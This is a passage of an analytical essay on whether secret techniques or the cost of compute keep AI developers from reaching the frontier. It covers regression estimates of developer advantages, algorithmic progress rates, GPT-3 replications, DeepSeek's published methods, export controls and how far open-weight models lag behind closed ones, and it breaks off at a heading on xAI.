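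ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

- The left side is the log-odds of the score y. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Percentages stop at 100, but log-odds can keep rising, which makes a straight-line relationship with compute more plausible.
- β₀ is a constant that sets the starting level.
- C is training compute, calculated as 6 × N × D. The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, or a score of 90% to 95%.
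- The period term is progress that all developers share. It measures how much better models with the same compute became between three periods of nine to twelve months.
- The developer term is the "secret sauce". It measures how much better a company's models are than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period.
- The model term is whatever remains, such as fine-tuning, specialisation, luck and errors in the data.

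### Converting an advantage into compute

A developer effect in log-odds is hard to interpret, so Mertens and colleagues convert it into a compute factor, M. They ask how many times more compute would produce the same improvement as an effect of size ν:

β log₁₀(M × C) = β log₁₀(C) + ν

The logarithm of M × C is log₁₀(M) + log₁₀(C), so β log₁₀(M) must equal ν. Therefore

M = 10^(ν/β) = 10^(ν/0.789)

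DeepSeek's effect is 0.282. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10^0.357 is about 2.3, so a small developer would need about 2.3 times as much compute to match a DeepSeek model. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, which gives 10^1.783, or about 60 times as much compute. The table applies the formula to all ten major developers.

| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
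| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | about 60 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | about 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

The standard error indicates how far off an estimate is likely to be. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, it is almost as large as the estimated effect, so none of the three effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's 95% range runs from a compute factor of about 0.2, which would make it less efficient than a small developer, to about 550. Each company apparently has three or fewer models in the data. Their models are also far larger than most of the others, so a small error in β causes a large error in the developer effect.

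The evidence of a proprietary advantage is therefore clearest for Microsoft and Nvidia, neither of which had a leading frontier model at the time. For the companies whose secrets matter most to the question of concentration, the study can't rule out either a very large advantage or no advantage at all.

A developer effect includes the benefits of good data, skilled engineers and larger models used as teachers, so it isn't a measure of secrecy. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released the weights of many of their models and described some of their methods, yet they have developer effects too.

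### Variation across all models

Compute, period and developer together explain 53% of the variation in scores among the 809 models. Mertens and colleagues divided this with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explains 32% of the variation in the full sample and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. Depending on the sample, developer effects explain 14–34% and shared progress explains 3–10%. The smallest samples have only 61 models, which makes it easier to mistake chance differences between companies for developer effects.

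The regression can't explain the remaining 32–47% of the variation. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile turn compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, and on a test of hard maths problems the gap is 186 times. If a company's secrets worked like a reliable recipe, its models would presumably be more alike. Specialisation may explain some of the gap, since a model tuned for one kind of task can do badly on a general test.

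### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

The figure of 80–90% comes from a separate calculation for the best models. Meta's Llama 2 70B was the top model in the earliest period, with a score of 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the top model in the latest, with 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point, because a logarithm has no natural zero. The change from one model to the other is easier to interpret, and the table shows it alongside a comparison of the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%.

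| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the study's data, training compute rose from 10^23.9 operations for Llama 2 to 10^27.6 for GPT-4.5, a factor of about 5,000. Multiplying the difference in exponents, 3.7, by 0.789 gives 2.9, which is more than the whole improvement. The −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's.

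### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

For GPT-4.5 and 15 other models, Mertens and colleagues used compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI's high estimates for the training run are 100,000 H100s and 165 days. Even at full theoretical speed, that many chips would perform only 2.8 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in that time. Using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges and a third of that speed gives about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

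Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company was aiming for "another 10x jump" after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so ten times as much would be 2.1 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI lists only 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, but it apparently inferred that number from test scores, so using it to explain the scores would be circular.

Here is how the result changes with each estimate if the rest of the regression stays the same:

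| GPT-4.5's training compute | Basis | Contribution of compute | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ | LifeArchitect.AI | +2.9 | 115% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Chips and training time | +2.2 | 87% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Ten times GPT-4 | +1.9 | 75% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Test scores | +1.5 | 59% |

Compute contributes the most to the performance difference in every row. Using the estimate that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4 also shrinks the model effect from −1.3 to about −0.3, so most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency may come from an error in the data.

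Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 16 outside estimates. DeepSeek V3 then had the top score, 73.2%, and compute contributed 1.5 of an improvement that should be about 1.8, judging by the scores. (The published breakdown gives a total of 2.5, although its parts add up to 1.2.) This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the compute figure for V3 is about 16 times what Epoch AI estimates for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The likely reason is that Mertens and colleagues counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters, when only 37 billion are active for any one token. With Epoch AI's figure, compute contributes about 0.55, or 30% of the improvement.

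The check therefore supports the main result less than it seems to. V3 probably outperforms Llama 2 mostly because of better methods and data, whereas GPT-4.5 probably does so mostly because of more compute.

### Why technique matters more for small models

Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Flan UL2 with about a fiftieth of the training compute. Less compute lowers the expected score, but developer effects and shared progress made up the difference, contributing about equally. With smaller developers included, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

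This follows partly from how the models are compared. Looking for the smallest model that reaches a fixed score will turn up models with unusually good methods, while looking for the highest score tends to turn up large models. Small models may also be easier to improve, because test runs are cheap enough for developers to try many designs and settings. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models tended to have lower compute factors, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

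Small models can also benefit from the compute used to train larger ones. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates of training compute usually leave out what the larger model needed, which makes the smaller one look more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A company with a large private model can therefore appear to have a better training method when its small model's performance actually depends on the compute used to train the large one.

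Know-how can therefore be enough for a newcomer to compete in cheap models for routine work. A proprietary technique that cuts compute tenfold can make such a model much cheaper to train, and cheaper to run if the model is also smaller.

### The missing reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because these models use additional compute when they answer, which the data don't include. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although compute was still the largest factor.

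The omission matters because reasoning was probably the most valuable secret of the period. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training would match the performance of a $200 million run. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to predicted performance, slightly more than all the shared progress between their first and last periods.

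GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, with less training compute. A regression on models up to March 2025 would not have predicted that. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the new training, and GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest compute estimate of any model, fits that forecast. So a private technique can briefly improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute, but the company that has it still needs more compute once others learn the technique.

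### From test scores to the number of developers

Mertens and colleagues infer that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. This is reasonable for test scores, but explaining the number of frontier developers requires several more steps of argument.

Compute explains most of the performance difference between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 partly because compute grew enormously in the roughly two years between them. Competitors at any one time differ much less in compute. OpenAI had only about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Anthropic spent about 18 times as much on compute as Zhipu did that year. Methods that are worth 2 to 60 times as much compute are large beside those differences. A company's methods could therefore strongly affect its rank among competitors even if they contribute little to the industry's progress over two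 years.

The regression may also attribute to compute some improvements that came from private methods, because it gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period. If a company improves its methods while it buys more chips, its later models benefit from both, and the regression cannot reliably separate the two effects.

A decomposition of scores also doesn't explain why other companies lack compute. They may be unable to raise the money, or investors may refuse to fund them because the companies don't know how to train a good model. In the second case secrecy would be the original cause, but the regression would show only that the company had few chips. The result fits the cost explanation well, but secrecy could still be the underlying cause if know-how attracts the money for compute.

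More compute may also eventually become less decisive. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson expects the performance gap between large and small developers to rise and then fall. Similarly, in the log-odds equation, ten times as much compute adds 19 percentage points to a score of 50% but only 5 to a score of 90%. This may only mean that the test is too easy for the best models, since harder tasks can still separate two models that both score above 90% on it.

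### How fast do algorithms improve?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier attempt to separate the effect of better methods from that of greater compute. Using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), with a 90% range of 2 to 22 months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the same eight-month figure.

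Later estimates vary widely because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale of capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) started from the falling price of using open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of capability. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* used contests in which entrants train a small model as quickly as possible. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that trained small models with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025.

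| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2–50 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | – |
| MIRI | 60 times | 16 with a different average |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5 times | – |
| Gundlach | 1.6 times, with data and model size fixed | – |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 |

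Mertens and colleagues calculate the rate by spreading a total 7.5-fold gain over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods. Almost all of that gain came between the first and second periods, so the average suggests a steadier rate than their data show.

Secrecy makes these rates hard to measure. Many estimates assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best private methods, the estimates can attribute the effect of one to the other. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower. The Epoch AI author's own best guess, which includes reasoning and other later stages of training, is about ten times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

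### Techniques that work better at scale

Most of these estimates assume that a technique saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. That holds only if old and new methods improve at the same rate as compute grows. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is A × C^(−a) with the old method and B × C^(−b) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute the new method saves:

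compute factor = k × C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant that depends on A, B and b. If a and b are equal, the factor is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the factor grows with C.

The difference can be small. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested a standard design, for which a was 0.1113, against a modified one, for which b was 0.1168. By the formula, the advantage grows by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute and nearly doubles over a millionfold increase.

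Replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer had a much larger effect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of both in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. At 2023's scale, they estimated that switching to an early form of the Transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352.

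Researchers also removed newer components from a Transformer to measure how much each had helped. Most components individually reduced the compute needed by less than half, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including those from switching from an LSTM to a Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold reduction in these small models.

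Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 3,360-fold total gain by 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the reconstructed gain came from two changes that help more in larger training runs: the Transformer and the better balance between model size and data that DeepMind published with Chinchilla. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. Large developers therefore gained far more than small ones from the same published ideas.

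The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the LSTM's curve by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023's scale, so a small error in its slope would change the result a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale. Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute became more valuable over time. Their estimate of β rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as expected if new methods worked better at scale, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

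Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which filtering training data helps at small scale but hurts performance with enough compute. It also cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In both, the advantage over ordinary models grows with compute, reaching 7 times at 10²² operations in one study and 20 times at 10²⁰ in the other. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed this advantage was a constant factor of two. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, but this is unsettled.

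In the experiment that Dwarkesh Podcast describes, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over six years, while better model designs cut it by a factor of only 3.7. The training runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and the experimenters suspect that careful data selection matters less for larger models. They think new designs helped mainly by letting developers use more compute, because training at a larger scale would otherwise have failed or become too slow. If they are right on both points, the leading developers' secret data recipes may be most useful to makers of small models, and their private designs to companies with enormous clusters.

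When a technique works only at scale, secrecy and cost are hard to treat as competing explanations, because a developer with few chips may be unable even to discover the technique. There is also the opposite risk. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers have to pay for large experiments to find out which ideas keep working. This may be why,AI research group Epoch AI notes, scaling laws, reasoning models and Transformer-based language models all came from OpenAI and Google, although poorer companies such as DeepSeek have had important ideas of their own.

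## What happened when methods were public but compute was scarce?

OpenAI published GPT-3's method in May 2020, but few could afford to train such a model. More recently, Chinese developers have come close to the frontier and published many of their methods, while American export controls limited the chips they could buy. If secrecy is the main barrier, published methods should let many newcomers catch up even when chips are scarce.

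### Who could copy GPT-3?

In late 2022 Ben Cottier compared GPT-3 with eight other language models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. The first successful copy of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after publication. It performed about as well and cost far less.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
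|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The ranges are Cottier's 90% intervals. Better chips account for part of the fall, since Meta's Nvidia A100s were up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI had used. Software helped too. OpenAI hadn't released the code it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia published a similar tool, Megatron-LM, and Meta built on it.

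Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle to building such models and that expertise came second. In an average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, but that ratio doesn't show which obstacle was harder to overcome, because people who had trained large models were rare whatever they earned. Cottier's estimates for reproducing GPT-3 suggest that extra spending on compute could replace a lot of know-how at that scale. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the skills and hardware to do it. With $10 million, a developer could afford failed runs and inefficient code, and would need only about four people with two years of full-time experience between them.

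Published methods let new companies enter the field. Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel both trained models of GPT-3's size or larger. However, Cottier was 85% confident that every such model came from an AI company with more than $10 million, sometimes working with a university or a state body. Groups without that much money depended on grants. BigScience, a research collaboration, trained its BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million.

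EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, set out to replicate GPT-3 with free computing from the cloud company CoreWeave. It stopped at a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Cottier counted this as an unsuccessful attempt, but members of EleutherAI objected that they had chosen to stop. If so, the case is weak evidence about whether a skilled group with little money could have replicated GPT-3, though EleutherAI would still have needed a donor for the chips.

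### What held back the rich labs

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI hadn't published, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

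This favours the secrecy explanation for companies that could already pay for the compute. A DeepMind researcher told Cottier that a team there had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push. OpenAI also delayed publishing GPT-3 by about four months, and DeepMind delayed publishing Gopher by about nine.

Meta's 23-month delay is harder to interpret because most of it came before Meta started the project. OPT took about 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta could have afforded $6 million at any time. The delay mostly reflects how long Meta took to decide that copying GPT-3 was worthwhile, and a shortage of compute can't explain it.

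Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up its imitators, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools. Interest grew most after programmers began posting what they had made with GPT-3, not when the paper came out. A published method may therefore have little effect until competitors believe it is worth the money.

These sums were small by later standards. OpenAI's research compute for 2024 cost about a hundred times as much as all the compute behind GPT-3. Published methods could help a start-up like AI21 Labs enter the field when the whole project cost $6 million to $49 million, but they would be less useful to a start-up that needed billions of dollars.

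### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024, with a technical report on how the company built the model. The report gives the model's size and the amount of training data (14.8 trillion tokens). It explains how DeepSeek trained with 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, and how it reduced the memory the model needs for long texts.

A month later, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method behind R1, its reasoning model. The method, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to how its score compares with the others:

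advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only one is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets about −0.6 and becomes less likely. GRPO saves compute because it doesn't need the second model that older methods usually needed to predict how good an answer would be.

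The R1 paper also describes two approaches that DeepSeek tried and abandoned: grading each step of the reasoning, and searching through a tree of possible steps. Developers rarely publish such failures. But DeepSeek didn't release its training data.

### What the $5.6 million covered

In its report, DeepSeek calculated the well-known $5.576 million cost of training V3 by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Those hours amount to about 57 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips.

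DeepSeek said this figure left out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also leaves out staff and the price of the chips, which would be about $61 million at $30,000 each. If the final run used 10–23% of research compute, as at OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax, V3's research compute cost roughly $25–56 million. That is still cheap for a model near the frontier, but it is five to ten times the headline figure.

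### Export controls

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. A year later, the United States barred sales of the H800 too. DeepSeek designed much of V3's training to get around the H800's slow connections, for example by having the chips calculate while data was in transit.

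Epoch AI suggests that developers with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a leading developer with a much larger training run loses more if an untested idea fails.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. Although he had every reason to blame the chips, he also thought that Chinese developers' methods were behind. He estimated that they needed twice as much compute as the best foreign developers because their model designs and training were weaker, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data. That fourfold handicap implies a substantial role for know-how. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, a developer that learned every technique 15 months late would have the same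 handicap.

Other statements put more weight on compute. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower world knowledge because it was trained with less compute than the leading closed models. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening."

A developer can also run short of compute after it finishes a model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to release the weights a week later, which would let other companies run the model on their own chips. A developer that is short of chips can reach more people by releasing its model's weights.

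The export controls are an imperfect experiment. Chinese developers can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, so they have had less compute than their American competitors, but the gap has varied and its size is unknown. The methods were also only partly public, since DeepSeek published its own but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly didn't.

### Similar scores with much less compute

The table pairs three Chinese open-weight models with slightly higher-scoring closed models, using Epoch AI's capability index and compute estimates. The scores for DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from the index's October 2025 edition, so they aren't comparable with the others.

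| Open-weight model (score) | Training compute | Closed model (score) | Training compute | Closed model came out | Difference in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (132.3) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (133.6) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2 months earlier | 8 times |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (146.5) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4 (147.4) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5 months earlier | about 120 times |
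| Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-5 (150.0) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 months earlier | 11 times |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, two to six months of progress would explain only a 1.2- to 1.7-fold difference, so something else must explain the rest. Epoch AI describes its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative and thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. The Chinese companies may also have trained on closed models' answers or prepared their models carefully for well-known tests.

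Even if the estimates for the closed models are several times too high, these developers came close to a leader's scores within half a year while using less compute for the final training run. Evidently, a company doesn't need to match the leader's training compute to come close to the leader's last model.

### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is how long a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does. Epoch AI measured it for each day from January to late May 2026 by taking the best open-weight model and finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months. The gap in capability was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

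*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 93 days on 3 December. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete.

Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on some specialised tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent figure of six to seven months for cyber tasks, and about seven months for a test in which models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

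A spring 2026 comparison of 17 tests produced the longest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, it measured the time between the first closed model passing that score and the first open model doing so.

| Measurement | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index, Epoch AI | January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months |
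| Capability index, Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Progress index, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber tasks, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Public tests among the 17 | Spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private tests among the 17 | Spring 2026 | 8–10 months |

### Why the estimates differ

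Much of the disagreement comes from whether developers can see the test questions in advance. If a test is public, developers can practise on similar questions, and some of the test's own questions may end up in the training data by accident. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October so that 60% of it depended on tests with private questions or answers, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open-weight models who co-founded the research company Trillium Labs, said he thought the old ranking had rated open-weight models too highly, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026).

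Hidden questions probably don't explain all nine extra points, because Artificial Analysis added harder coding and science tasks at the same time, and the closed models may be better at those. Private tests can also be unfair to open-weight models. Testers who want to keep their questions from the developer often run the model through another hosting company, and a badly configured host can make the model perform slightly worse.

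The measured lag between closed and open models also depends on how Epoch AI counts ties. Its scores are uncertain, so it recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows from four months to six.

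The date of measurement can change the answer by weeks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, Raschka calculates, the model was 64 days behind. It was 93 days behind by 3 December because nobody had released a better open-weight model in the meantime. If the lag is L days at release and the next improvement comes T days later, the average over that period is

average lag = L + T/2

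If L is 64 days and the wait is 100 days, the average lag is 114 days. Lags measured on release day therefore look shorter than averages like Epoch AI's.

The kind of task also matters. On AISI's short cyber tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In AISI's longer tests, a model has to break into a simulated network on its own. On one of these, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months before it. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

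GLM-5.2 also caught up with models from before a large jump in April 2026, when AISI saw unusually big gains from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those gains. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

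The estimated lag also depends on which developers count as followers. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months, more than twice its estimate for open-weight models over nearly the same period. Meta probably accounts for much of the difference, because its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. Meta had plenty of chips, so its short lag is weak evidence about whether a developer can keep up without them.

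A lag in months also doesn't show how much worse the follower's model is. If the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every D months, a lag of L months means that they can handle tasks

2^(L/D)

times as long. Mozilla puts D at 5.5 months, so its lag of 4.4 months corresponds to tasks 1.74 times as long. A lag of nine months, as on the private tests, would correspond to tasks about three times as long.

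*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) warns against measuring every model with one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period in which people designed it. The paper says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95, a modest difference that understates how much more customers can now do with an open-weight model.

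The private tests are probably better evidence than the public ones of whether secrets keep competitors out, because a model can do well on a familiar test even if its developer hasn't learned the leader's methods.

### What a lag of a few months means

How far behind should a developer be if it knows everything the leaders know but has fewer chips? If the leaders have R times as much compute, and the combination of more compute and better algorithms is worth a factor of g each year, then

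lag in months = 12 × log(R) / log(g)

Spending on leading models has grown about 2.4-fold a year, chips have improved 1.4-fold a year, and algorithms perhaps threefold. Together, these increase effective compute about tenfold a year (g ≈ 10). A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute should therefore be about 12 months behind, even if it learns every new technique immediately.

The measured lags are all shorter than the formula predicts. Either compute matters less than the formula assumes, or Chinese developers have found ways to make up for having less of it. Distillation is the obvious candidate. If distillation and other savings shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage to 2.5-fold, the expected lag is about five months. The lag on public tests is roughly the same, so secrecy would explain almost none of it. The lag on private tests is about nine months, which leaves four months unexplained.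 At these growth rates, learning every technique nine months late would add about four months.

These numbers are rough, and g in particular could be quite different. But they make it hard to believe that the leaders have kept many important techniques to themselves for years. If they had, developers with a fraction of the compute would be much further behind.

The followers have rarely taken the lead, however. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States. On another index, they came closest in July 2026, when Kimi K3 ranked third overall, three points behind Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis. The index did not yet rely mainly on private tests.

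A shortage of compute would explain this pattern well. Good ideas spread in both directions, so when DeepSeek publishes a technique, OpenAI can use it too, with many more chips. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. But reliance on copying could also explain the pattern, because a developer that copies the leaders' methods or trains on their models' answers will tend to stay behind them, however many chips it has.

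Changes in the lag might help separate these explanations, but so far the measurements disagree. The lag has shrunk on AISI's cyber tests since 2025. On the 17 tests, it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the overall lag has been fairly stable because the difference in compute has been too.

The publication of R1's method gives some support to the cost explanation. It encouraged several Chinese companies to release more weights, including Baidu, which had kept its models closed. But Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, which have since released some of the strongest open-weight models, were all training large models before R1 came out. Meituan, a more recent arrival, already had a large food-delivery business to pay for its chips. DeepSeek's papers seem to have helped companies that already had money and engineers more than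 companies starting from nothing.

### The leaked Google memo

In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is something that protects a company from competitors. Llama's weights had leaked two months earlier, and hobbyists were already adapting the model on ordinary computers. They used LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The researcher expected open developers to overtake Google and OpenAI, and thought customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

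The author was right that free models would stay close behind the leading ones and that the leaders couldn't keep their methods secret for long. The prediction about customers has held up poorly, since OpenAI and Anthropic earn more than half of the market's revenue. The author also treated adapting a model as nearly the same as building one, although Meta had already paid to train Llama. Three years later, the open-weight models closest to the frontier come from companies that train them on large clusters, and even Moonshot didn't have enough chips to serve its customers.

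## Can a company with enough money buy its way to the frontier?

If cost is the only barrier, a company that can pay for as many chips as the leaders have should catch up about as fast as it can install them. xAI and Meta have tried hardest to catch up this way, and both came close to the top. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple could also afford to try but have put less into it. By contrast, the founders of Anthropic and several start-ups had the know-how before they had much money.

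### xAI

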